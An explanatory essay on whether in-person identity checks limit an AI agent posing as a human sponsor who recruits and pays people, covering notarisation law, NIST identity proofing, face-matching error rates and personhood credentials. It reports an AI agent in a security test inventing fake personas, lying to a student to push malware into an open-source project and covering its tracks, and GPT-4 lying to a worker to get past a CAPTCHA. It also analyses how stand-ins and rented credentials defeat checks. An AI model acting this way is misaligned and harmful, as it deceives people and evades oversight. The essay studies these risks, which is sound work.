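# In-person checks as a limit on an AI posing as a human sponsor

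## The claim that an AI sponsor cannot show up

In-person checks require a person to be physically present at a given place, or in front of equipment that the checking party controls. Examples include a notary watching a client sign a deed, a bank clerk comparing a face with a passport, and a jobseeker insisting on meeting an employer before starting work. AI agents are programs that use a language model to take actions such as sending email or making payments. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence are interested in in-person checks because these agents can write to people, pay them and instruct them under a human name, but cannot appear in person.

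Suppose an AI agent contacts a freelancer online, claims to be a private investor, and offers money for a series of small jobs, such as collecting parcels, renting a storage unit, and registering a company. The AI is the *sponsor*, the party that sets the tasks and pays for them, and the freelancer is the *recruit*. After a few weeks, someone asks the investor to prove who he is. This may be the freelancer, who has become suspicious, or the office that registers the company. Whoever makes such a check and acts on its result is the *verifier*.

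A verifier who accepts a video call or a passport scan is making a *remote check*, which runs over a network and relies on the other person's own camera, device and surroundings. If the verifier requires the sponsor to appear in person, an AI cannot do so, but it could ask or pay somebody to go. Anyone who acts between a sponsor and a recruit or an institution is an *intermediary*, and an intermediary who appears in person where the verifier asked for the sponsor is a *stand-in*. Acting for someone else is not inherently suspect, and much ordinary business is done this way. The legal term for the person on whose behalf and authority another person acts is *principal*.

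It is also not new for recruits to be deceived about whom they will serve. In espionage this is called *false-flag recruitment*, and it now happens online too. The Government of Canada's *Professional networking sites and online job platforms* (2026), an alert from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, warns about Chinese military intelligence officers and their affiliates who pose as staff of consultancies, think tanks or human resources firms and advertise for foreign policy and defence analysts. An applicant who responds is in much the same position as the freelancer, but if the applicant insists on a meeting, the intelligence service can send an officer. An AI sponsor has no colleagues with bodies to send, hence the hope that physical presence could be a hard limit on what it can do.

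### Two kinds of verifier

Recruits ask for proof because they want to know whom they serve. They are not required to ask, and most have no procedure for checking, no training in examining documents and no system for recording the answers. They also depend on the sponsor's money, which makes it awkward to insist. If a suspicious recruit leaves, the sponsor can look for a less curious one. But recruits can ask anything at any time, and they can quit just because they feel uneasy.

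Banks, notaries and registries ask a narrower question, roughly who will answer for this account, signature or entry. They ask because law or liability requires it, and they follow a written procedure and keep records, so a clerk will want the passport even when nothing seems wrong. But an institution has little reason to care whether the customer is the person in charge, and its rules may let one person act for another. A sponsor that one bank turns away can try another, though there are far fewer banks than freelancers and they tend to ask similar questions.

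These differences matter because the same meeting can settle one question and leave the other open. A recruit who shakes hands with "the investor" learns that some human is willing to play the part. Similarly, when a registry checks a director's passport, it learns who the director is, but perhaps not who gives the director instructions.

### Why proof at a distance has weakened

Remote checks used to rely on the difficulty of imitating a particular person's face and voice live on a call. In November 2026, prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men over an alleged fraud that took about $129 million. According to The Korea Times' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs, attorneys* (2026), prosecutors allege that the men emailed company accounting departments in the name of the chief executive, then arranged a phone or video call on which AI mimicked the executive's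 voice and sometimes the image. The "executive" then passed the employee on to another member of the group, who posed as a lawyer at a major firm. The victims therefore often heard the same story from two apparently independent people, at little expense to the group. The case has not yet gone to trial.

One episode in the case shows that a check can be made by the person approached or by someone outside the conversation. IBTimes UK's *Three Men Indicted Over Alleged $129 Million AI Fraud* (2026) reports that in October 2024 an employee of a New York investment bank allegedly fell for the story and authorised a transfer of about $2.8 million, which the bank's back office then stopped. The employee was in the position of a recruit, persuaded by a voice and a plausible errand, while the back office had never been on the call.

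Employers who hire remotely have run into the same weakness. Harrison Tang, chief operating officer of the people-search company Spokeo, told IT Brew in *So you hired a deepfake. Now what?* that his firm dismissed a new employee within hours, partly because the man who logged in to start work had no moustache and the man in the interview had a prominent one. The interview had presumably shown a real face, but it belonged to someone else, and nothing in the remote process linked the person interviewed to the person who started work. The Pragmatic Engineer's *AI fakers* describes how another company, Vidoc, added an onsite interview as the last step of its hiring after it suspected an applicant of using false documents and an AI filter over his face. Vidoc had no recording, only impressions and notes, so whether the applicant was a fake remains unsettled. Its response still suggests that meeting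 in person is the obvious fallback when a verifier stops trusting video.

In 2024, Steven Adler and colleagues used a similar idea to propose "personhood credentials", digital proofs that their holder is a real person.

### Agents with invented identities

In all of these cases, a human was behind the deception. The best-documented case of an AI agent inventing people on its own comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times in July 2026 with seven models. The agents had to solve a challenge inside a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI deliberately left them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' misuse filters, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities.

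In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted on the live internet, and AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the 19 were part of one Mythos 5 agent's sustained attempt to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer into approving the change.

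Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to improve his résumé, intervened. He told Reuters, in an interview that NDTV ran as *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, that he noticed malware hidden in an update proposed by a user called miraholt31 and posted a warning. The miraholt31 account replied that the update was harmless, and a second account, supposedly belonging to Lena Brandt, an engineer in Germany, agreed. Demir began to doubt himself, but he checked his reading of the code with Anthropic's Claude chatbot and stood by his warning. The project's creator rejected the update.

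The pattern resembles that of the chief executive and the lawyer in the alleged fraud. A reference is useful because it comes from someone else, but at a distance one party can supply both the claim and the reference. In person, one person would have had to appear as the chief executive and another as the lawyer.

In this case, the code failed. In Reuters's reconstruction of the exchange, nobody asked Lena Brandt to prove that she existed, and the agent's personas never had to pass any identity check beyond what it takes to open an account. Demir won the argument, but he learned that he had been arguing with an AI when AISI contacted him. "I actually thought it was a human because it was clearly lying to me," he said. AISI found the agent separately on 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes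 from. AISI ended all the runs within an hour.

AISI gives several reasons for caution about this case. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its proper scope, though agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were sound. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. The case also involves only one agent in one exercise, which is a very small sample.

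The agent was not a sponsor either. It sought a stranger's approval and offered no job or pay. As of November 2026, there is no confirmed public case of a misaligned AI (one that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend) directing human recruits. AISI stated in August that it had "no clear indication" of similar activity outside testing. The AISI case supports only the conclusion that a current model can, without being asked, invent people and use them to try to influence a real person over several days. The tests do not show whether such a model could keep a recruit loyal for months or answer one who demanded a meeting.

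### The argument in four premises

The case for physical presence as a limit on an AI sponsor has four parts.

1. Only a human body can pass certain checks.
2. A hired body cannot pass them for the sponsor.
3. The sponsor cannot do without them.
4. Hiring bodies exposes the arrangement.

It is almost self-evident that today's AIs cannot sit down opposite a notary. But this limits only what an AI can do itself, and a sponsor's work consists of getting other people to do things. A review of AI deception by Peter Park of MIT and his co-authors, reported by Big Think, includes a small example. GPT-4 got past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out, by asking a worker on an online task site to solve it. The worker asked whether the client was a robot and accepted its false reply that it was a person with poor eyesight. A human solved the puzzle, as its designers intended, but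 the AI still got past it.

Cass, an agent that the mathematician Hannah Fry and the engineer Brendan Maginnis equipped with email, social media accounts and a payment card, failed where GPT-4 succeeded. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) describes how Fry's team asked it to buy 50 paperclips. Cass found a bargain but could not get past the seller's anti-bot checks, and ran up more than $100 in computing costs in the attempt. GPT-4 could not pass such a barrier itself either, but it found a person to do it, and the website accepted any person. Semafor notes that safety activists have long warned about agents that pay humans to work for them. Marketplaces where agents can do so now exist, though a reporter who offered his services on one found little real work there, as Futurism's *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* recounts.

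The argument needs the premise about hired people to get from "an AI cannot do this itself" to "an AI cannot get this done". The check must require the particular person who stands behind the enterprise, and it must detect when someone else has come instead. A turnstile that opens for any person does not meet these requirements, even though it is a physical check.

An AI's inability to show up limits it as a sponsor only if it has to pass in-person checks. Many checks would stop an AI that had to pass them but wouldn't harm one that could find another recruit. If a recruit will work only for a patron they have met in person, and can somehow tell the patron from a stand-in, no AI can pass that check. The sponsor loses that recruit, but it loses very little unless every useful recruit insists on the same check.

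The premises about bodies, substitutes and necessity must all be true of the same check. Suppose a meeting with a recruit cannot be faked but recruits rarely demand one, while a bank visit is unavoidable but a stand-in can make it. Each premise is then true of at least one check, but there is no hard limit. Presence is a hard limit if and only if there is something the sponsor must have, such as a way to hold money, and every route to it passes through at least one check that needs a body and accepts no substitute. The evidence for this has to come check by check, from what notaries, banks and wary recruits actually require.

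The premise about exposure still applies if stand-ins can pass every check that matters, because each one has seen something and is therefore an *exposure point*, meaning a person, place, record or device through which someone can discover the arrangement. For illustration, if each stand-in had an independent 5% chance of exposing the whole arrangement, the chance that it stays hidden after *n* stand-ins would be 0.95ⁿ, which is about 77% for five and 36% for twenty. In practice the risks would not be independent, since one recruit who goes to the police may lead them to the rest. The risk is serious for a sponsor with large plans and mild for one that needs a single signature. In both cases, a patient, careless or lucky sponsor can take the risk, so exposure alone does not make in-person checks an absolute barrier.

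Deterrence also depends on what a sponsor loses if discovered. A human patron who is found out may go to prison. When Demir challenged the AISI agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered carrying on under a new identity. One agent in the tests left instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed. An agent that can make another persona loses little when one is exposed. Demir's warning ended the attack on the project but did not reveal that a machine was behind it. It took the traffic alert at the computers where the agent was running to stop the agent itself.

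An AI sponsor can also give itself away without a hired stand-in. Fry's team told Cass not to share anything sensitive with a software engineer called George, who was Fry on another phone. When "George" claimed that Cass's memory was about to vanish and that only full disclosure could restore it, Cass handed over its passwords and posted them on a public website. Hired stand-ins add a different kind of evidence, because they have names and addresses, and an investigator can find and question them long after the accounts have gone.

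## What a check made in person proves

A face-to-face meeting can leave someone believing four different things about the other person:

- (a) *Presence*: a living person is here now.
- (b) *Match*: this person is the one this document describes.
- (c) *Authorship*: this person is the one who has been writing to the recruit.
- (d) *Backing*: this person has real authority or money behind them.

In ordinary life these four things usually occur together, so people rarely distinguish them. A plumber who arrives at the agreed time in a company van is a living person, would match his driving licence, probably took the phone call, and has a firm that will answer for his work. With an AI sponsor, some of the four can be true without the others, because the person at the meeting didn't write the messages.

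### The technician and the foundation officer

In an invented case, Ines, a freelance technician, installs air-quality sensors on rooftops for a foundation she knows only through messages. Daniel Marsh, who signs as its programme officer, pays her every Friday. After a month she starts to wonder why a foundation wants sensors on those roofs, and she tells Marsh she will do no more work until he meets her and proves who he is. A man comes to the café she has chosen.

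He could be one of three people. He may be Marsh himself, an employee of a real foundation who wrote every message. He may be an actor whom an AI sponsor hired to play Marsh for an hour. Or he may be a courier whom the AI sent with a letter of introduction, and who doesn't claim to be anyone else.

In every version of the case, Ines can confirm that the man is there as soon as he sits down. His visit shows that whoever writes to her can get a person to a café. But a sponsor that can pay for work on a roof can also pay someone to visit, so the writer may still be an AI.

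She then asks for identification. Marsh shows a passport in the name of Daniel Marsh. The courier sees no reason to refuse and shows a driving licence with his own face and name. The actor's genuine document has the wrong name on it. To show identification in Marsh's name, he would need to use a forged document or another man's, which is a crime almost everywhere and much more to ask of him than an hour of acting. He is more likely to make an excuse, such as having left his passport at the hotel.

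The request for identification makes the deception harder for the actor only because Ines already had a name to compare. If the messages had always come under the actor's own name, his passport would match, and she would know only that a man of that name exists and came to the café. An identity document connects a face to a name but doesn't show whether either has anything to do with the messages.

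A hired person can claim to have written the messages only by lying, as the actor does. Marsh tells the truth when he says that he wrote to Ines, and the courier, if she asks, says that he has never heard of the sensors. Ines can test a man who claims to be her sponsor on something from the correspondence, such as the roof where she dropped a drill. A correct answer shows that he has read the messages, but an actor may have read them too, and a wrong answer may mean only that Marsh, who deals with forty contractors, forgot about the drill. Her questions could catch an unprepared actor, but they can't confirm that a man is honest.

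Backing is the hardest of the four to check in person. Marsh's authority comes from the foundation, but his passport does not name his employer. Ines would learn more by finding the foundation's number herself and calling to ask whether he works there. Backing also includes money, and the sponsor has some, since she has received a month of payments. An AI sponsor with funds can honestly provide the money, but not a foundation or anyone accountable for what the sensors are for.

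| What Ines wants to establish | Honest officer | Hired actor | Courier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Presence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (b) Match | Yes, as Daniel Marsh | Only in his own name | Yes, in his own name |
| (c) Authorship | Yes | No, and he lies about it | No, and he tells her so |
| (d) Backing | Authority and money, but the meeting shows neither | Money only, and it is the sponsor's | Money only, and it is the sponsor's |

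The honest officer and the actor differ in authorship and authority, the two things Ines wanted to know about, and she can observe neither directly. The courier would be the most useful person for her to meet, because he has no part to play and can tell her who booked him and how. An AI sponsor that sends a truthful person therefore gives its recruit a lead to follow.

### Who controls the camera

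Institutions have put a lot of work into checking presence and match. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the identity guidelines that federal agencies follow. One part, SP 800-63A-4 (2025), covers how a person first proves who they are to an organisation that will then give them an account.

NIST's *Identity Proofing Overview* divides identity proofing into three steps. In *resolution*, the organisation collects enough documents and personal details to pick out one real person from the population it serves. In *validation*, it confirms that the documents are genuine and that the details agree with a reliable source, such as the office that issues driving licences. In *verification*, it confirms that the applicant is the person to whom the issuer gave the documents. The guidelines do not cover whether the applicant is suitable for a service or entitled to it.

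An applicant may bring someone to vouch for them, for instance to confirm that they are homeless. That person may support the applicant's claims but may not act on the applicant's behalf, so nobody can go through the process in someone else's place. But a person can go through it as themselves on a third party's instructions, with every document in order. The nearest thing to a safeguard against this is a rule that staff who attend a session must be trained to recognise signs of manipulation, coercion and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information), and must have a way to flag possible fraud. Staff may notice if the person is frightened, but someone who happily believes he is opening an account for his employer may show no such signs.

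The guidelines classify checks by where they happen and whether staff take part. An *on-site* check happens in a place and on equipment that the organisation controls, while a *remote* check happens wherever the applicant is, on the applicant's own phone or computer. A trained member of staff takes part in an *attended* check, while software alone handles an *unattended* one. A phone app that photographs a driving licence and then a face is remote and unattended, and a video call with an examiner is remote and attended. A lobby machine that works without staff is on-site and unattended, and a counter with a clerk is on-site and attended.

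NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* sets three levels of assurance, and an organisation may use any of these types at the lower two. One route at the middle level involves no face comparison. The organisation posts a code to an address it has confirmed with an authoritative source, and the applicant enters the code. NIST accepts this because waiting for the post seriously hinders bulk attacks, but it acknowledges that relatives, close associates and people who redirect mail can defeat it. The code shows only that somebody can open the post at that address, which an AI sponsor cannot do itself but a recruit who lives there can.

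The highest level allows only on-site, attended checks. The applicant needs no better documents than at the middle level, but the organisation must also take and keep a *biometric sample*, a record of a physical feature such as a fingerprint or a face. An examiner in the room must inspect the source of the sample for putty, glue or other unnatural material, and make sure that the sample came from the applicant. NIST says the extra requirements are meant to protect against impersonation. They would be hard to meet outside a controlled site, because an organisation that receives a fingerprint over a network has only a file, and has to infer that a finger has just produced it.

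According to NIST, the stored sample is used to recover a lost account, to stop the person from later denying that they enrolled, and to confirm that the same person is present if the organisation hands over the login device on another day. A stand-in who enrols in his own name therefore ties the account to his own body. If the sponsor loses access, the same man has to come back to recover the account, and any investigators would find his fingerprint in the file.

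One variant of the highest level counts a check as "on-site" even when the examiner is elsewhere, watching by video while the applicant sits at a kiosk that the organisation controls. The organisation must monitor the whole session through high-resolution video, keep the applicant's every action clearly visible during the checks, and read documents with scanners built into the kiosk. It must also protect the kiosk from tampering and have technicians inspect it periodically.

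When an examiner in another city looks at an applicant's face through a kiosk, the check may qualify for the highest level. If the same examiner does this over the applicant's own laptop, the check can reach the middle level at most. The difference is who controls the camera. An AI can feed invented video into its own end of a call, so NIST requires defences against injected and altered video in remote sessions. At a kiosk, a person has to be physically present. Notaries who witness signatures by video face the same distinction.

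Ines's check in the café meets none of these standards. It gives her some assurance, because she chose the place and sees the person face to face rather than on video. But she has no scanner, no training and no file to add a fingerprint to.

### How often examiners accept the wrong face

A match depends on a person or machine comparing a face with a photograph, and people are worse at this than they expect. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) tested thirty officers at their desks in the Sydney Passport Office on a normal working day. Thirty-four students took turns approaching them with numbered cards. The officer typed in the number, and a laptop showed a photo for up to ten seconds. About half the time it was the student's own photo, and otherwise it was a photo of the student in the group who looked most like them. The students did not know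 which photo was on the screen, so their behaviour could not reveal the answer.

The officers accepted 14% of the wrong photos and rejected 6% of the right ones. The test was easier than real work in some ways. The photos were only days old, whereas a passport photo may be years old. Each lookalike came from a group of only 17 people of the same sex, and a real impostor can choose from far more faces. But the officers had only ten seconds, and half the photos were wrong, a much higher share than at a real counter. The 14% is therefore not the rate at which passport offices let impostors through.

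The two error rates show roughly how much a match proves. Suppose Ines thinks it equally likely that the man in the café is Marsh or an impostor carrying Marsh's passport. If she compares faces as well as the officers did, she would accept Marsh 94% of the time and the impostor 14% of the time. After a match, the chance that he is an impostor falls from 50% to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.94), or about 13%.

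It is reasonable to assume that she is as good as a passport officer, because the officers had no clear advantage over other people. Those with decades of service did no better than recent recruits, and nearly all had taken a training module on comparing faces. On a standard test in which people judge pairs of photographs, the officers scored 79% and the general population scored 81%, a difference that could be due to chance. White and colleagues also compared officers with students on photos taken some time apart. The officers took much longer over each pair and did slightly better than the students in only one of four conditions.

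Some people made no errors, while others scored below 70% on tasks where guessing would give 50%. The researchers therefore recommend that employers select staff for this ability, since experience does not seem to produce it. One reason experience doesn't help may be that officers seldom find out when they have been wrong.

A later paper, *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018), reports that people matching faces make errors up to 20% of the time, even with high-quality photos and uniform lighting. They get worse at spotting mismatches during long sessions and under time pressure, both of which are normal at a border.

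Adding face-recognition software to an identity check may still leave human judgment as the weakest part of the process. In passport offices, the software searches a large set of photos and returns a list of possible matches for an officer to judge. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, a 2015 study, found that officers who did this about 60 times a day made an error on roughly every second list, no better than untrained students. Judging such a list is harder than comparing one face with one passport, so this error rate can't be applied to checks at a bank counter.

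*Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification*, a 2018 review, describes how improvements in passports have made it difficult to replace the photo, so an impostor may instead travel on the genuine passport of a person who resembles them. The check then depends on comparing the traveller's face with the photo. Even at the highest level of the NIST guidelines, an organisation may have an examiner do this by eye, although automated comparison is also an option.

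These errors only matter, though, when a stand-in pretends to be someone else. An examiner who never made a mistake would correctly accept a hired person who used their own passport.

### Carrying an appearance in a credential

Personhood credentials are meant to let people prove their physical presence once and reuse the proof. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at OpenAI, Microsoft, Oxford and elsewhere, bases its proposal on two limits of AI. AI systems "cannot convincingly mimic people offline", and they cannot break the best modern cryptography. The offline limit keeps machines from enrolling, and the cryptography keeps them from forging a credential afterwards.

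One design for such a system works roughly like this. A person applies to an issuer, perhaps a government, which checks that they are real and have not already received a credential from it. The person has a pair of linked numbers, a public key and a private key. The issuer adds the public key to its list, and only the person knows the private key. To show a website that they are human, the person uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, which proves that they hold the private key for some public key on the list without revealing which one. Their device also computes a number from the credential and the website's identity. The website can use this number to detect a second registration, but not to follow the person to other websites.

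The person may not have to visit the issuer. Adler and colleagues accept a passport as evidence because its holder must have gone through in-person steps to get it. Those steps may have taken place years earlier, with a different organization.

Of Ines's four questions, a credential is designed to answer only the one about presence, in a form that can be checked later. It shows a website that some person enrolled, but not that person's name, so it doesn't establish a match. It also doesn't show who is typing. If Marsh's account on a freelancing site carried such a credential, Ines could conclude that a human being had verified the account, and little more.

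After an in-person check, a credential's owner can lend it, sell it or lose it to a thief, and an AI can then use it without appearing in person. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They expect "authentication farms" to emerge if a service allows unlimited use of each credential, with people verifying accounts and then passing them to AIs, much as workers already solve CAPTCHAs for bots. They also describe a user who hands a verified dating profile to an AI agent and directs it to run a romance scam.

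Issuers can make credentials expire quickly, or check from time to time that the original owner still has them, so that a stolen or purchased credential soon stops working. According to the paper, periodic checks are hard to reconcile with privacy, and short expiry may be easier. Issuers can also limit each person to one credential. This makes credentials scarce and gives people a reason to keep theirs, because anyone who sells one cannot easily get another. If a website catches a scammer, it can suspend the credential so that the scammer cannot keep returning under new names. A person could hold credentials from different issuers, but only a few.

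These replies work best against an attacker who needs thousands of accounts, because scarce credentials make a fake crowd much more expensive. An AI posing as one human sponsor needs only one credential, and only until the job ends.

Experience with an earlier system suggests that people will sell their credentials. Idena, a small online network, verified its members with a test they all took at the same time, so that nobody could take it twice. According to research by Ohlhaver and colleagues, cited in Porcelli's *Clear Human Web* (2026), the membership broke up into hidden pools. Most pools had an operator, or "puppeteer", who used other members' keys and in the better cases paid for them. As of May 2022, 23 parties held roughly 40% or more of the accounts. The members were real people, and the tests had correctly established their presence. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) concludes more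 generally that such guarantees hold only to the extent that people cannot resell or share the credential and automated agents cannot generate it.

Porcelli, an independent researcher, has designed a scheme that limits how many different visitors one person can appear to be on a website. It builds on the digital identity wallets that European Union member states must offer their residents. A person shows their state-issued identity data to an issuer and receives a limited number of anonymous tokens, and their browser uses one each time it starts a session on a participating website. If the website accepts several issuers, and issuer *i* gives each person *kᵢ* tokens per period, one person can appear there as at most *k₁ + k₂ + …* different visitors in that period. With two issuers and five tokens from each, the limit is ten. The limit holds because every session uses up a token that the website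 has not seen before, and unused tokens expire.

The same limit caps what a person can rent out. In the ideal version, each person has one appearance per website, so someone who sells theirs cannot appear on that site themselves. The cap depends on honest issuers and on each person registering only once with each issuer, which today's wallets do not enforce. As Porcelli says, the scheme also cannot distinguish a token rented to a stranger from one that its owner gave to their own software assistant.

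Renting a credential may also expose a sponsor less than hiring someone to appear in person does. The actor in the café sees Ines, hears her questions and can describe the job afterwards. Someone who rents out a token may never learn what it was for, and the token does not lead back to them, so the privacy that protects honest users also removes a witness. Adler and colleagues see credentials as a way to show that a real person stands behind an AI agent, but they acknowledge that someone harmed by the agent would have to identify its principal to sue, and that a credential alone does not make this possible.

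### Could a robot turn up?

All of this assumes that whoever shows up at the café is human. The claim that AI cannot pass as a person offline dates from 2024, and advances in engineering could make it false.

DroidUp, a Shanghai start-up, presented a humanoid robot called Moya in early 2026. Fox News' *Warm-skinned AI robot with camera eyes is seriously creepy* reports that Moya walks, has cameras behind its eyes, responds with small facial movements, and keeps its body at roughly human temperature. It adds that anyone can tell at first glance that Moya is a robot, because its skin looks like plastic, its eyes seem vacant and its movements are slightly wrong. DroidUp says the walk is "92% accurate" but doesn't make clear how it calculated the figure. According to Thubron, in *Warm skin, eye contact, and microexpressions*, Moya is 5 feet 5 inches tall and weighs 70 pounds, around half the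 usual weight of an adult that height.

Robot faces are improving separately. Researchers at Columbia University built a robot face with 26 motors that learned to move its lips by watching itself in a mirror and then watching people on YouTube. BGR's *A Humanoid Robot Learned Expressions From YouTube, And The Results Are Terrifying* reports that it could lip-sync in several languages but had trouble with sounds such as "B" and "W". *Уже не просто машины*, from the Ukrainian news agency УНИАН, describes Chinese companies showing heads with synthetic skin that blink, follow faces and imitate emotions in real time. In these demonstrations, the maker chooses the setting and the audience knows it is looking at a robot, so none of them tests whether a robot could fool a stranger who expects a human.

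Near-human realism may work against a machine that makes mistakes. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) report in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* that people grow more suspicious of a humanoid robot that makes errors, especially when it is an expressive conversation partner. Ines is already suspicious, so she would be hard to convince.

On this evidence, a robot in 2026 could not pass even the test of presence in a face-to-face meeting, and an examiner who inspects fingertips for glue would be harder to fool. An unattended kiosk has no examiner to notice anything odd, but a robot would still have to impersonate a particular person, because it would need a document with a portrait that it resembled.

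There is also little reason to send a robot to the check. Moya, a humanoid robot expected to launch in late 2026, will reportedly cost about $173,000. A person can be hired for an afternoon's pay, doesn't have to imitate a human, and has their own passport.

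## Notarisation and the meaning of personal appearance

Ines's meeting in the café left no record that anyone else could use. A notary turns a similar meeting into a document that strangers can rely on. In the United States, a notary public is someone a state commissions to witness signatures and take oaths. According to *Remote Electronic Notarization*, a guide from the National Association of Secretaries of State, the purpose of notarisation is to prevent fraud and forgery. In every state, the signer must appear personally before the notary, who must verify the signer's identity.

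In an *acknowledgment*, the most familiar notarial act, the notary certifies that a person appeared, that the notary identified them as the signer, and that they signed willingly. The notary does not certify that the document is true. If Marsh gives Ines a notarised letter describing his foundation and its sensors, she knows that somebody with identification in Marsh's name signed it. The letter gives her written evidence of presence and match, but she still has only his word for authorship and backing.

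She could ask for a *jurat* instead, in which the signer swears before the notary that the contents are true. The notary still doesn't investigate the contents, but an actor who had agreed to play a part for an hour would have to commit the crime of swearing falsely in front of an official who has just looked at his identification.

A 2026 Alabama law lets notaries refuse to act on transactions they know or suspect are illegal, false or deceptive. Few would be suspicious of a one-page letter about air quality, and their low fees give them little reason to investigate. The Pennsylvania Association of Notaries' *Bill Tracking Report* (2026) lists a New York proposal to raise certain notaries' fees from two dollars to five.

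### How a video call came to count as appearing

Until about 2000, notaries worked on paper. State and federal laws then let them sign electronically, but the signer still had to be in the room. In 2011, Virginia became the first state to let signers appear remotely by live audio and video. Montana followed in 2015, and Nevada and Texas in 2017. In 2018, NASS adopted standards that widened the definition of personal appearance to include video, though it took no position on whether states should allow remote appearance.

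The pandemic then pushed many states to adopt emergency measures, which the National Notary Association's *States Take Emergency Action On Remote Notarization And Signers’ ID* (2020) tracked. Some became permanent. Alabama, for example, made remote notarisation permanent on 1 July 2021.

The statutes kept the requirement of personal appearance but let a remote check satisfy it, provided the notary had more evidence of identity than an in-person signing requires. The 2018 standards call for a combination of methods, such as *knowledge-based authentication* (questions whose answers come from records about the person) and *credential analysis* (an automated examination of the identity document).

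The Alabama Legislature's *SB292* (2026) sets out the state's current rules for remote notarisation. The notary must be in Alabama and the signer somewhere in the United States. Unless the notary already knows the signer, the signer must present two valid government identity documents, at least one showing their face and signature, and the notary must also check their identity against public or private data sources. The notary must judge whether the signer understands the transaction and is acting freely. The notary must also record the call, with clear images of any identity document and the act of signing, and keep the recording for seven years. The papers then go to the notary, who signs them in ink.

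An Alabama notary must also refuse to proceed if the signer's image "appears to be artificially generated". This rule bears most directly on an AI posing as a signer, but it only helps if the notary notices the fake. In the alleged $129 million fraud, prosecutors say accounting staff who knew of the chief executive accepted an imitation of him. A notary usually doesn't know what the signer looks or sounds like, and has to rely on the documents and data checks.

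### What the figure of 47 states counts

NASS says that 47 states and the District of Columbia have a law allowing remote electronic notarisation. Other published figures range from 42 to 49, mostly because sources count different things.

- The American Land Title Association, ALTA, gives 48 states and the District, but includes those that only issued an executive order.
- Motto (2026), in *Is Remote Online Notarization Legal and Available in All States?*, writes for Proof, a company that sells the service. His headline figure is 49 states, but further down he counts 42 with laws in force, three with laws that have not taken effect and five with none.
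- National Notary Association's *Remote Online Notarization* (2012), a guide last updated in 2024, explains that Alabama and Connecticut allow remote notarisation on paper documents only. The association therefore doesn't count them as states with remote *online* notarisation, and they are among Motto's five.

Adding Motto's 42 and three to the two paper-only states gives 47, which matches NASS. That leaves Georgia, Mississippi and South Carolina without a permanent law. The match is an inference from the published categories, but it makes 47 the best figure for states with a law of some kind. Fewer states let a notary do this today, because California's law takes effect only in 2030. NASS also gave 47 in September 2021, but that total included temporary emergency orders.

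The count also matters less than it seems, because a signer can often use a notary in another state. In Motto's example, a Virginia notary acts for a signer in Mississippi under Virginia's rules, and Mississippi can accept the result. He says such documents are good in all 50 states, a claim that benefits a company that sells them, but he notes that Connecticut bars remote notarisation for local property closings, even by notaries from elsewhere. The institution that receives the document may also have its own policy.

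In *Warner, Cramer Reintroduce Bipartisan Bill to Authorize Remote Online Notarizations Nationwide* (2025), Senator Mark Warner's office gives uneven rules and recognition as the reason for a federal law. The bill is the U.S. Senate's *Securing and Enabling Commerce Using Remote and Electronic Notarization Act of 2025* (2025), or SECURE Notarization Act. It would let a live video appearance satisfy any state or federal requirement to appear before a notary, if the transaction affects interstate commerce or relates to a public act, record or court proceeding in the notary's state. The notary could identify the signer by personal knowledge, by at least two different third-party checks of data sources, or by the oath of a credible witness who knows the signer and whom the notary has also identified. The notary would have to keep a recording for at least five years, or ten where state law sets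 no period. Unlike Alabama's rules, the bill would allow some signers to be outside the country.

When last reported, on 1 July 2026, both versions of the bill were still in the committees that received them in spring 2025, according to the Pennsylvania association's tracker. NAHB's *House Approves Remote Notary Bill* (2023) reported that an earlier version passed the House in February 2023, but that version was never enacted.

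### The deed ban that Alabama did not pass

Some legislatures are tightening the rules in response to property fraud, in which an impostor sells someone else's land. The Alabama Property Protection Act of 2026 (SB292) at first appears to be the clearest return to physical presence, because its title includes the words "to prohibit remote notarization of deeds for certain transactions". The Pennsylvania tracker repeats those words in its summary. The governor signed the act on 16 April 2026, and it took effect on 1 October.

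The enacted text does not contain the ban. Its section on notaries still lets a signer appear by two-way video and excludes only absentee ballot papers and other voting matters. National Notary Association's *AL Senate Bill 292* summarises the changes for notaries and lists no restriction on deeds. The mismatch dates back at least to the Alabama Legislature's *HB426* (2026), the House version introduced in February, whose synopsis also includes a ban that is missing from its section on notaries. The synopsis wording may be left over from an earlier draft.

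Alabama tightened identity checks. An estate agent must get government identification and ownership records from a stranger they haven't met in person before agreeing to sell property for them. For some properties, including vacant ones without a mortgage, the settlement agent must verify the seller's identity before closing. HB426 had also recommended that title agents handling a remote closing choose a notary near the owner, so that someone independent would be physically present. It recommended written proof of authority from anyone selling for a company too. Neither recommendation is in the final act.

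Other states have concentrated on records and identification. According to the tracker, Virginia no longer lets notaries identify signers by personal knowledge and now requires them to keep records of non-electronic acts for at least five years. Rhode Island lets notaries refuse people who don't provide enough information to prove their identity. Utah Legislature's *Notary Amendments* (2026) requires notaries commissioned from May 2026 to keep a journal. The tracker also describes an Arizona law requiring a thumbprint in the notary's journal, though its Alabama entry shows the risk of relying on a summary. Most of these measures make an impostor easier to identify later, and none ends notarisation by video.

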